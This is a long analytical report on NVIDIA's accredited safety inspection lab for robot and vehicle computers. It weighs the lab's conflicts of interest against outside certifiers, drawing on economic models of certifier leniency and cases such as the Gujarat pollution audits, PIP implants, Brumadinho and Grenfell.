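| TÜV Rheinland | inspects IGX Thor and its safety software; assessed NVIDIA's driving system; helped develop Halos SAFE |
| TÜV SÜD | certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process; inspected the Thor chip and the core safety software for cars |
| CertX | belongs to the lab's ecosystem |
| SGS | owns CertX |
| UL Solutions | none |
| exida | none |

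In its press release in Automotive World, SGS announced that CertX had joined the lab's ecosystem and recognises the lab's reports. SGS owns CertX, so two of the six names belong to one group. NVIDIA says the lab's more than 40 companies include "certification bodies" but doesn't say which ones, so UL Solutions or exida may also be members.

The announcements do not explain what recognition involves. It could mean that a certifier accepts a lab report as one piece of evidence and rechecks the important findings, or that the certifier skips whatever the lab has already covered. European Accreditation expects a certifier to analyse the conflict of interest before relying on a Type C body, but none of the announcements mentions such an analysis.

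### "Independent" inspection by a second party

ANAB's scope of accreditation classes the lab as a "Type C (second party) body", but NVIDIA and its accreditor have repeatedly used the word "independent". ANSI used the phrase "Advancing Independent Assurance for Physical AI Safety" in a June 2026 headline. Riccardo Mariani, who heads industry safety at NVIDIA and is the contact person named in the scope, promised "rigorous, independent evaluation" when ANAB widened the accreditation in 2025. NVIDIA also advertises "independent inspection" on the lab's page and in *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

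Calling the lab "independent" is defensible in one sense, since it would probably count as an independent organisation under IEC 61508. ANSI's text also describes the accreditation as "independent verification" of how the lab operates, which is correct because ANAB is separate from NVIDIA.

But most buyers would take "independent inspection" to mean that the inspector has no stake in the product, and ANAB's classification of the lab as a second party, not a third party, rules that out. "Second party" is an awkward label for a company that does not intend to buy or use the robot, though it fits better when NVIDIA checks a sensor that it wants to combine with its own computer.

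NVIDIA was more careful in its own January 2025 announcement, which described the lab as complementing "independent third-party certification bodies" such as TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and exida. In 2026, ANAB's director, Doug Leonard, was also careful, mentioning only competence and impartiality, which accredited bodies of every type must have.

### NVIDIA's case for the lab

The best argument for the lab is that NVIDIA knows the platform better than anyone. NVIDIA counts more than 22,000 safety mechanisms in IGX Thor. Its inspectors can ask the engineer who designed a particular mechanism what happens if a customer runs it at half the intended frequency, while an outside assessor may have to rely on the safety manual.

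The lab can also find mistakes early. NVIDIA says confirming correct integration reduces the risk of delays from problems that emerge late in development, which is plausible for mistakes such as the missing connection between the safety microcontroller and the brakes. The customer also gets documents it can reuse with the certifier and, at least for cars, a single inspection covering functional safety, cybersecurity and AI.

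NVIDIA can also point out that it doesn't ask anyone to rely on the lab alone, since an outside agency still decides on final certification and outside assessors have examined NVIDIA's own products. It also has a reason to be strict, because if a humanoid with an NVIDIA computer injures a worker, news reports will probably name NVIDIA, and other robot makers may then hesitate to buy from it.

The strength of these arguments depends on whether the lab's work adds to the certifier's work or replaces some of it. If the certifier still does all its usual checks, the inspection can only help, because it is an extra check by people who know the chip. But NVIDIA also says that partners need not re-evaluate the platform from scratch and can concentrate on their own software, "dramatically reducing time and cost to certification". Some of that saving would come from having fewer mistakes to correct.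 The rest has to come from checks that the certifier no longer makes, and for those the customer is relying on NVIDIA.

Leaving the platform out of an assessment is reasonable if somebody outside NVIDIA has already assessed it for the same use. In June 2026 it was not yet clear that anyone had done so for robots. In its technical account of Halos for Robotics, NVIDIA called the platform "preassessed" and said that outside assessments confirmed compliance for both vehicles and robots. But according to the press release of the same day, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor and the safety software for "functional safety certification readiness", and TÜV SÜD's inspection had been for ISO 26262, the car standard. A robot maker should ask for the IEC 61508 certificate before leaving the platform out of its own assessment.

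### Where NVIDIA's interests conflict

NVIDIA writes most of the criteria. This is partly unavoidable, because only a chip's maker can state the conditions under which its safety claims hold. But the lab's task is to check conformity with NVIDIA's application note, so it can pass a robot even when a condition in the note is missing or too lax. For example, if the chip's behavior in a cold store at minus 25 degrees is missing from the application note, an outside certifier might notice the gap, while the lab can pass a robot that follows the note but fails at that temperature.

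NVIDIA also has some influence over the outside standards. It is the convenor, roughly the chair, for work on IEC 61508 and on ISO/IEC TS 22440, the coming standard for AI in safety functions. It also contributes to the draft standard for balancing robots. A critic might find this less worrying than the in-house criteria, because many countries and companies take part in the work and national standards bodies vote on the result.

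NVIDIA's commercial interest is more direct. Every robot that passes contains an NVIDIA computer, and a customer stuck in a long inspection may delay its orders or switch to another chip. NVIDIA advertises the lab as a way to speed up certification, which puts pressure on inspectors even if no manager speaks to them. Fear of a bad accident gives NVIDIA a reason to be strict, but a delayed order affects the next quarter's results, years before an accident that may never happen.

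杨 writes in *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*, a Chinese report on the launch of Halos for Robotics, that NVIDIA's engineers also help customers pass by carrying out checks in advance and assisting with engineering changes where necessary. Type C status allows this if different people do the inspecting and the helping, but 杨 does not say whether these engineers belong to the lab. In practice, an inspector can easily slip from one job into the other. They can record as an open point that "the error signal does not reach the brakes", but if they also sketch the missing circuit, they have started to design the robot and will be judging their own idea at the next audit.

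Customers also have to show their safety documents to a company that may compete with them. NVIDIA does not make robots, so Agility and Boston Dynamics mainly have to trust the lab to keep their secrets from each other. Carmakers can run either NVIDIA's driving software or their own on its hardware, and a carmaker that has written an alternative to NVIDIA's software must give NVIDIA's lab an analysis of where that alternative fails. Texas Instruments and NXP, both members, sell processors for driver assistance, as NVIDIA does. ISO/IEC 17020 requires the lab to keep such information confidential, but an outsider cannot easily check that it does.

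The hardest conflict arises when the fault is in NVIDIA's own product. Suppose three robot makers switch off the chip's start-up self-test because it sometimes fails for no apparent reason. The lab can record three integration errors, or it can conclude that the self-test is defective, which would affect every customer and might stop deliveries. An inspector at NVIDIA is well placed to spot the pattern and can get the fault repaired quickly, but NVIDIA then decides when to tell the other customers. The inspection also isn't designed to find such faults, because it treats the platform as already assessed.

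NVIDIA's design for automated trailer loading shows how awkward this could become. Autonomous forklifts often slow down or stop inside a trailer because their sensors misidentify the walls and cargo as obstacles. In NVIDIA's design, cameras on the building watch the loading area. If they detect no people, the system mutes the forklift's safety sensors, and it reactivates them when somebody walks in. A monitoring program also reactivates them if a camera is blocked or the light fails. But if the cameras have a clear view and the neural network still fails to detect a worker, the forklift's sensors are muted when they are needed.

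TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept, so NVIDIA is not the only company to have judged it. Several companies, including lab member KION, are developing products from the same blueprint. If an inspector at the lab thought the muting went too far in KION's version, they would be criticising an idea that their employer, NVIDIA, publishes and promotes.

The conflicts over criteria and platform faults seem the most serious of these, because an outside certifier is least able to make up for them. It can repeat a check that the lab judged too leniently, but it cannot easily discover a chip fault that NVIDIA has not disclosed.

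### Is the lab a gateway to NVIDIA's platform?

Some commentators see the lab mainly as a commercial move. Liang (2026) states this view in the headline *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*. A Chinese analysis by 钛媒体, *机器人进工厂，先过英伟达这一关* (roughly, "To enter the factory, robots must first get past NVIDIA"), calls the lab the first toll gate of the robot age.

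The Chinese article compares Halos with CUDA, the programming tools that NVIDIA gave away from 2006. Developers built so much software on CUDA that moving to a rival's chips now costs more than the chips do. The article argues that Halos adds a "compliance lock". Changing the hardware or software architecture during development can invalidate earlier certification work, so a robot maker that has taken its design through the lab has another reason to stay with NVIDIA.

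The article estimates that certification normally takes four to five years and could take about two with the lab's help. It gives no source for these figures, and NVIDIA's announcements contain no comparable ones. If the lab shortened certification by anywhere near that much, a start-up with three years of funding would have little choice but to use it, because it would otherwise run out of money before being certified.

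No law requires a certificate from the lab, and a robot maker can take an NVIDIA-based design straight to TÜV SÜD or any other certifier. Even without the lab, robot makers would be locked in to their chip supplier to some degree, because changing a certified safety computer is expensive whoever made it. The new chip comes with a new safety manual and new conditions.

The lab offers an advantage that rivals' customers cannot get. It inspects integration with NVIDIA's platform, so a robot built on another company's processor has nothing for it to inspect, and a certificate earned on IGX Thor is of little use if the robot's maker switches to another company's processor. NVIDIA calls the lab "the entry point to NVIDIA Halos" on its page. The word "gateway" is too strong as long as robot makers can still go directly to certifiers on equal terms. It would become accurate if certifiers handled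 robots with a lab certificate faster than equally good robots without one, but the published announcements don't show whether they do.

### The lab under the 2026 edition

The lab is accredited under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020. It could not be Type A under the 2026 edition either, because the accredited body named on the certificate is NVIDIA Corporation, which supplies the computers.

NVIDIA probably could not successfully argue that the item inspected is sometimes only a partner's product, such as an image sensor from Sony, which NVIDIA neither makes nor competes with. The lab inspects how the sensor works with NVIDIA's computer, and NVIDIA's Hyperion platform for cars combines computers with sensors, so NVIDIA has an interest in the supply of both.

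The lab will therefore become Type non-A when it moves to the new edition, by March 2029 at the latest. If ANAB renews the accreditation for another two years under the old edition, the lab could keep its current label until January 2029. After the move, a buyer will have to read the name on the certificate to learn that the inspector belongs to the company that sold the computer.

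## Does hiring an outside assessor remove the conflict of interest?

Hiring an outside assessor removes only part of the conflict. A certifier such as exida or DEKRA sells no robot computers, so unlike NVIDIA's lab, it has no platform of its own to protect. But the robot maker chooses the certifier, pays its fee and can take the next robot to a competing certifier. Type A status doesn't solve this for inspection bodies, because it doesn't rule out ordinary fees.

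### When leniency pays

A simple formula shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose a certifier makes a yearly profit *f* on its fees and could gain *b* by passing a robot that should fail. The gain might be a bigger contract, or the cost of tests it skips. If it stays honest, it keeps its future fees. A discount factor δ expresses what next year's money is worth today, so the future fees are worth δf + δ²f + δ³f and so on, which adds up to δf/(1 − δ). If the certifier has a chance *p* of being caught, and loses all future fees when it is, leniency pays whenever

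b > p × δf/(1 − δ)

With a yearly profit of €100,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, the future fees are worth €900,000. The result then depends heavily on detection:

| Chance of being caught | When | Leniency pays if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | at once | €900,000 |
| 10% | at once | €90,000 |
| 10% | five years later | about €53,000 |
| 1% | at once | €9,000 |

The formula assumes that the certifier cares only about money, that a scandal ends its business, and that an honest certifier keeps its client. The last assumption is doubtful, because a maker whose robot fails certification can hire a different certifier next time.

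Suppose instead that a strict verdict always loses the client, and that the certifier has N equally profitable clients. A strict certifier keeps N − 1 of them, while a lenient one keeps all N unless it is caught, in which case it loses them all. With a probability p of being caught, the lenient certifier keeps (1 − p)N clients on average, which is more than N − 1 whenever pN is less than 1. At a 10% chance of being caught, a certifier with fewer than 10 clients therefore gains by being lenient, even without a bribe.

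A large testing group has more reason to be honest than a small specialist because it has more to lose, but only if a scandal would drive its clients away. If the group lost just a fifth of its clients in a scandal, the number of clients it would need for honesty to be in its interest would rise from 10 to 50.

### When reputation is enough

The formula simplifies a model from Strausz's *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2004). In each period, a new producer brings to market a product whose quality lies anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers learn the quality only after they buy the product, so they always detect a false certificate, and they never trust that certifier again.

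The certifier charges a price P and spends c on each examination. Only producers with a quality above 2P find certification worth the price, so a share 1 − 2P of them buy it. A producer with a bad product could sell it uncertified for P, or for 1 with a false top certificate, and would pay a bribe of up to 1 − P for the difference. The certifier gets only a share λ of the bribe's value, because hiding a bribe is costly. Rearranged, Strausz's condition for honesty is

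λ(1 − P) ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2P)(P − c)

The left side is the value of the bribe and the right side is the value of future honest profits. If a certifier charges very little, its future profits are too small to outweigh the bribe. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, examinations are free and bribes keep their full value. At a price of 0.1, the bribe is worth 0.9 and future profits are worth 0.72, so the certifier cheats. At a price of 0.25, the bribe is worth 0.75 and future profits are worth 1.125, so it stays honest.

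Certifiers that share a market each have fewer customers, and price competition lowers their fees. Each therefore has less future income to protect by staying honest. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly, which suggests that more certifiers may not mean better ones.

Strausz's model also supports outside assessment. When ten producers take turns selling a product, a producer that vouches for its own goods stays honest only if the discount factor is at least 0.96, because its next sale is far off. A single certifier that serves all ten can stay honest at 0.85. Strausz also notes that documented cases of bought certificates are fairly rare.

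### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best direct evidence on who should choose and pay the assessor comes from India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plant hired and paid the auditor. The safeguards looked respectable on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

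In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | the plant | the researchers, at random |
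| Who paid | the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | a central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | none that affected the auditor | unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | none | in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

The old audits badly understated pollution. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of readings were above the legal limit, while engineers from independent colleges who went back to the plants found that 59% were. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid less for an average audit than proper measurements would have cost the auditor, so some auditors probably never took the readings they reported. This fits Strausz's point about low prices.

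Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors. False reporting didn't stop completely. In the final round, 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

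Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise of less than 3 points in the share of readings within the limits. Once reports became more honest, the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts because they were the most likely to be penalised. The regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but usually did so, or threatened to, when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

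The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment and central payment from those of the other changes, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. There is weaker evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an unsupervised auditor could take the money without auditing more accurately. The Gujarat experiment therefore supports proposals to assign assessors and pool their fees only if those proposals also include repeat checks.

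### Inspection stations that compete for drivers

Plants in Gujarat could shop around for a lenient auditor. Two studies of vehicle inspection examine what happens when there are more inspectors to choose from.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete on it. Most stations also repair cars, and a loyal customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

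Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%. That sounds negligible, but only 7% of cars fail, so one more rival gets about 1 in every 100 of them through. The researchers did not assign stations to locations at random, and busy districts may differ in other ways. Two comparisons make leniency the likeliest explanation, though:

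- Stations that test only their own fleets, such as those of the New York City police, did not pass more cars when other stations were nearby. They had no customers to lose.
- The effect appeared in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, and almost vanished in newer ones. Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, and the rules make this trick easier with the older cars.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each local market. About half of the markets have only one. The paper used data from more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When a competitor arrived, the chance of passing at the existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Pass rates began to rise two quarters before the competitor opened,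 perhaps because the existing company wanted a reputation for easy passes by then.

The increase was greatest in markets that had been monopolies, and further competitors added little. This could explain why the effect was small in New York, where most stations already had competition. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, a market with several companies.

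*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026) proposes giving each market to a single company, chosen by public tender. The first version of the study calls this the only solution, while the later version's abstract claims only that it works. More notified bodies for robots would shorten the queue for assessments, but the finding suggests a drawback, since a maker with a weak product would have more places to seek certification.

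### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland was certifying that they met safety rules. The fraud became known in 2010.

In its defence, TÜV Rheinland maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). It also called the fraud "undetectable", Medical Xpress (2018) reported after a French Supreme Court ruling that the victims' lawyers welcomed.

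The European Court of Justice largely accepted the first argument. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reports the court's ruling that certifiers do not have to visit factories to inspect medical products and may rely on the manufacturer's data. But the court added that a certifier must act if it has evidence that a device might not meet requirements.

An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence rejected the second argument in February 2021. The judges held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The case involved more than 13,000 women, and the court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay each claimant €3,000.

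Other courts have disagreed, even within France. In May 2021 a Paris appeal court ruled in favour of compensation in a case brought by 2,700 women (Cyprus Mail, 2021), though it also dismissed many claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Both sides appealed, and the French Supreme Court was still ruling on the liability cases in May 2023 (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023). In the criminal case against PIP's executives, the same court recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud (Citeline, *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*).

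TÜV Rheinland won every case in Germany. Its *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims.

The case is weak evidence about whether fees bias assessors, because the reported rulings depend on how much TÜV Rheinland had to check, not on whether it went easy on PIP to keep a client. It is much better evidence about the limits of document review. An assessor with no stake in a product can still certify a fraud if it sees only what the maker shows it. The check the Aix judges had in mind required little work, since it only involved comparing PIP's purchases with its output. A robot certifier could do something similar by buying a few robots on the open market and comparing their software with the version it assessed.

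### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed about 270 people. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had certified that the dam was stable.

The accusations are more serious than in the PIP case. According to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), by the Berlin human rights organisation ECCHR, the subsidiary certified the dam despite documented signs of structural problems. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre summarises the allegation that the assessors used new, faulty calculation methods to declare the dam safe when they should have refused to.

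TÜV SÜD says it has no legal responsibility for the collapse. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021), it said it believed its Brazilian division and Vale had complied with the local laws and standards of the time.

The courts have moved slowly. A Munich court held the first civil hearing in September 2021, according to Reuters' *Germany's TÜV Süd "shirking responsibility" over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears* (2021). After three more days of hearings in May 2026, expert evidence and witnesses were still to come, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' law firm. In Brazil, the criminal trial of employees of both companies opened in February 2026. German prosecutors expected to finish their own investigation by early 2027.

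If the allegations are true, Brumadinho is close to the fee model, because an assessor had reason to refuse and might have lost a major client by refusing. No court had established this by May 2026. Whether or not the accusation about calculation methods is true, assessors who want a particular answer don't have to falsify a measurement if they can choose a method that produces it. Somebody who wanted a person detector to pass could likewise pick test images with good light and few kneeling workers.

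The lawsuit also shows how liability could make leniency less profitable. About 1,400 claimants want roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). If a certifier in the fee model had a 10% chance of paying that sum at once, leniency would be profitable only if it earned the certifier more than about €60 million, compared with €90,000 when it risks only its future fees. The deterrent is weaker in practice because a court may award much less, and more than seven years after the collapse TÜV SÜD still did not know whether it would have to pay anything.

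### The certificates behind Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) examined how combustible products had received reassuring certificates.

The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, issued a certificate in 2008 for the type of cladding panel later used on Grenfell Tower. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panel in a flat version that builders riveted to the wall and in a folded version called a cassette. The cassette did far worse in fire tests, and Arconic did not give those results to the BBA. The certificate did not distinguish between the two versions, and the builders used cassettes on the tower.

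The BBA said in its defence that Arconic had misled it. The inquiry agreed that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger, but it also found the BBA's work incompetent. It concluded that the BBA had not managed the conflict between examining products rigorously and attracting and keeping customers, an underlying problem that closely matches the fee model.

The inquiry also criticised UKAS, the body that had accredited the BBA. It found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour, and that UKAS relied too much on the organisations it assessed to be candid and did not always follow up the failings it found. An accreditation body sees only a sample of a certifier's files, so UKAS could hardly have discovered test results that Arconic had hidden from the BBA, but it could have noticed that the BBA was not asking for enough evidence.

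Another finding was that Kingspan, an insulation manufacturer, relied on a 2005 fire test to sell boards it had begun making differently in 2006. A robot maker that retrains its person detector and keeps advertising the old certificate would be doing much the same.

The inquiry could not rule on civil or criminal liability, and the police were still investigating when it reported. It recommended that a new construction regulator also take over product testing and certification. In 2025 the British government accepted the idea of a single regulator but did not want it to certify products, because it thought this would create a new conflict of interest inside the regulator.

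### How far this carries over to AI hardware

Robot makers choose and pay their assessors, almost exactly as Gujarat's plants did, and a specialist in humanoids may have so few clients that losing one matters. The size of the effects in Gujarat probably does not apply to robots, so the 29% of pollution readings that were false is not an estimate of the share of false robot certificates.

A robot maker has some reason to want an assessor who finds faults first, because it loses sales and may have to pay damages if its machine injures somebody. A driver whose car pollutes suffers almost none of the harm, and so gains from a false pass. The Chilean study offers weak evidence that this difference matters. After a competitor arrived, air pollution rose by about 20% but accidents did not detectably increase, possibly because drivers repair dangerous defects even when the car has passed. But this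 incentive is not always enough, since PIP used bad silicone even though its customers were bound to suffer from it.

Faulty assessments are harder to catch for robots than for chimneys. A regulator can measure a chimney again within days, but a robot's detector that fails to detect kneeling workers may run for years before anyone is hurt, and investigators may then blame the warehouse. In the fee model, this means the assessor's chance of being caught is low and the penalty comes late.

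The penalty may also be smaller than the model assumes. TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD both became notified bodies under the new Machinery Regulation after the PIP and Brumadinho cases. That may be fair, given the German rulings on PIP and the lack of a judgment on Brumadinho, but it shows that a large assessor can survive a scandal that would ruin a small one.

The three cases are famous because outside assessment failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. They also do not show that in-house assessment would have done better. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

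Repeat checks look like the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy, and they would work for some claims about robots. Suppose a certifier reports that a detector misses 1 approach in 10,000 when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. A second laboratory could run 3,000 approaches and object if the detector missed two or more. It would catch the false figure about 80% of the time and wrongly object to a correct one about 4% of the time. At one approach a minute, the test would take 50 hours, which is practical for a sample of products.

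Repeat checks would help less with findings that rest on judgement, such as whether a safety case is convincing. If a second assessor disagreed with the first, it would be hard to tell whether the first had been lenient or had just judged differently.

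## On what conditions have regulators accepted laboratories run by manufacturers?

The American aviation regulator authorised Boeing employees to do certification work on the 737 MAX on its behalf. Regulators of toys and pressure vessels have also accepted work by a company's own laboratory or inspectors, under various conditions. These cases are a closer comparison for NVIDIA's lab than the outside assessors are, because in each of them somebody had to decide what could make up for an obvious conflict of interest. The comparison is imperfect because the people and labs in these cases mostly check their own company's products, while NVIDIA's lab checks its customers' products.

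### Firewalled laboratories for children's products

In the United States, makers and importers of many children's products must have them tested by a third-party laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted. The law generally excludes a laboratory that the product's manufacturer owns, manages or controls. The CPSC's final rule (CPSC, 2013) explains that the law makes an exception for a laboratory that is sufficiently protected from its owner's influence, which it calls a *firewalled* laboratory. By 2010, the CPSC had accepted 11 firewalled laboratories, at least two of which belonged to the toy maker Mattel.

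The detailed conditions are in part 1112 of the consumer product rules, under the heading Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the types of third party conformity assessment bodies?* A laboratory that tests a manufacturer's products needs firewalled status if any of these is true:

- the manufacturer holds at least 10% of the laboratory, directly or through other companies;
- the same parent company owns both;
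- the manufacturer can appoint any member of the laboratory's board, or its chair;
- the manufacturer can hire or dismiss the laboratory's staff or set their pay.

The last two count even if the manufacturer has never used the power. Indirect stakes multiply along the chain of ownership, as they did in OSHA's Curtis-Straus case.

A firewalled laboratory needs the same ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation as any other. Its written procedures must also protect its results from undue influence, require it to tell the CPSC immediately if anybody tries to hide or influence a result, and let staff report such attempts to the CPSC in confidence. The laboratory trains its staff in these procedures every year and submits signed attendance records. It also sends the CPSC charts that name its staff and show whom they report to, including anyone outside the laboratory.

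The Commission then decides on each laboratory by formal order. To accept one, it must find that doing so would protect consumers at least as well as the manufacturer's use of an independent laboratory. This is a much higher standard than the internal separation that ISO/IEC 17020 requires of a Type non-A body.

The manufacturer, not its laboratory, issues the product's certificate. The laboratory may test only against the rules in its accepted scope and must use the CPSC's test method if there is one, which leaves fairly little room for lenient judgement. For example, paint on a toy may contain at most 90 parts per million of lead, and the CPSC can buy the same toy and measure it again. A regulator would find it much harder to catch a laboratory that had been too lenient about a robot maker's analysis of possible failures.

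The CPSC requires a firewall only when a laboratory tests its owner's products, and treats the laboratory as independent when it tests anyone else's. The rule does not address a component supplier's interest in the sale of its customer's product. If the same rule covered robots, NVIDIA's lab could inspect Agility's humanoid without a firewall, because Agility makes the robot.

### The argument over one board seat

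The CPSC approved the rule unanimously in 2013, but Commissioner Nancy Nord objected to its test for whether a manufacturer controls a laboratory. The CPSC's staff had proposed counting a manufacturer as controlling a laboratory if it could appoint a majority of the board, but the final rule changed this to "any" member. In a statement attached to the CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2013), Nord called the change a "solution in search of a problem", since nobody had shown that manufacturers were using board seats to influence laboratories. She also complained that the test would apply even to a laboratory that did no work for the manufacturer that could appoint the board member.

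Commissioner Robert Adler replied that a laboratory is not independent if a customer can force it to accept a director, regardless of how persuasive that director is. He saw nothing wrong with the arrangement as long as everybody knew about it, and pointed out that the laboratory could still do the work as a firewalled laboratory.

Nord's reading of the statute is more persuasive than Adler's. Congress wrote "owned, managed, or controlled" for manufacturers, and one seat on a board of nine is not control in the usual sense. Adler's phrase "in whole or in part" comes from the provision on government laboratories. But Nord's complaint about laboratories that do no work for the manufacturer seems mistaken, because the rule requires a firewall only if the laboratory intends to test that manufacturer's products. Being classed as firewalled requires extra paperwork and a Commission decision, which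 seems reasonable when a customer can choose one of the laboratory's directors.

The Commission was less strict about contracts. It dropped a proposal to require a firewall when a manufacturer's contract limited which other customers the laboratory could serve. A laboratory that depends on one client in this way may face more pressure than one with a single outside director.

### How the firewalled laboratories have worked

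In September 2025, 37 of the CPSC's 702 accepted laboratories were firewalled, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency. For a new firewalled applicant, two reviewers check the documents, staff look for past violations among products linked to the laboratory, and a committee recommends a decision to the commissioners. All laboratories must renew their acceptance every two years.

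The commissioners have had doubts about this process. In July 2022 they unanimously renewed the acceptance of a laboratory owned by Step2, a toy maker, and in the same statement announced a review of how the agency approves such laboratories. Hoehn-Saric, Baiocco and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Joint Statement of Chair Alex Hoehn-Saric and Commissioners Dana Baiocco* that the CPSC relies largely on accreditation bodies to judge laboratories' competence and safeguards. According to Product Safety Letter, the CPSC could review only documents, such as a policy against undue influence, and Commissioner Peter Feldman wondered whether such policies meant much in a Chinese factory. The requirement for a Commission decision has also become a weaker safeguard, because from August 2025 the Commission had only one member.

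The known cases of fraud involve laboratories that are not run by manufacturers. In 2024 the CPSC permanently withdrew its acceptance of two Chinese laboratories, both of which GAO classes as independent. One had put another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 test reports over roughly ten years. A Chinese authority had penalised the other for issuing false reports. CPSC (2026) announced that the agency dropped four more Chinese laboratories in January 2026, for reasons that included falsified reports and concealed loss of accreditation. Judging by their names, these were also commercial testing companies.

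None of the six withdrawals involved a firewalled laboratory, but six is too few to show that the firewalls work. Firewalled laboratories make up about 5% of the total, so if they were as likely as the others to be caught, there would be a 72% chance of finding none among six withdrawals. If they were twice as likely, the chance would be 53%. The CPSC also depends heavily on tips, since outside parties prompted 19 of its 21 investigations between 2014 and August 2025. Fewer outsiders see the work of a factory laboratory that tests only for its owner, so it may well generate fewer tips.

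Some evidence suggests that the CPSC uses its powers. In June 2025 it made the laboratory of Jetta, a Chinese manufacturer, inactive pending more information about the laboratory's firewall. The agency did not have to prove that any test was false. GAO found the CPSC's oversight of independent laboratories too weak. The agency looked for suspicious patterns of violations only among firewalled laboratories, and GAO recommended that it do the same for the rest.

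### In-house bodies in the European Union

EU product law accepts manufacturers' laboratories for a narrower set of tasks. Decision No 768/2008/EC, a template for EU product laws, allows *accredited in-house bodies*. Such a body must be a separate and identifiable part of its company, and a national accreditation body must accredit it. Neither the body nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, use or maintain the products they assess. The body may work only for its own company, and its reporting lines must protect its impartiality.

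An in-house body can replace a notified body in only four procedures. In these, the manufacturer is responsible for the product's conformity, and the in-house body tests particular features of each unit or checks samples at random intervals. For example, a maker of drinking glasses with a measuring line could use its in-house body for sample checks under the EU's law on measuring instruments. An in-house body can't carry out type-examination, so it never decides whether a new design is safe.

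A manufacturer can use this option only if the law covering its product has adopted it. The Machinery Regulation contains none of the four procedures, so a robot maker cannot have an in-house body assess a person detector with self-evolving behaviour and must use a notified body. NVIDIA's lab would not qualify under any of these laws as it now operates, because it works for other companies.

### User inspectorates for pressure equipment

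A chemical company may have hundreds of pressure vessels and pipes, and staff who know what flows through them. The Pressure Equipment Directive, 2014/68/EU, allows a member state to authorise such a company's own inspectors as a *user inspectorate*. The inspectorate can then do some of the work of a notified body, including examining a single custom-built vessel.

The inspectorate may act only for the group of companies it belongs to, and the equipment it approves may be used only at sites the group operates. The group must have a common safety policy for designing, making, inspecting, maintaining and using its pressure equipment. The equipment may not carry the CE marking, so it cannot circulate freely in the EU as other approved products can.

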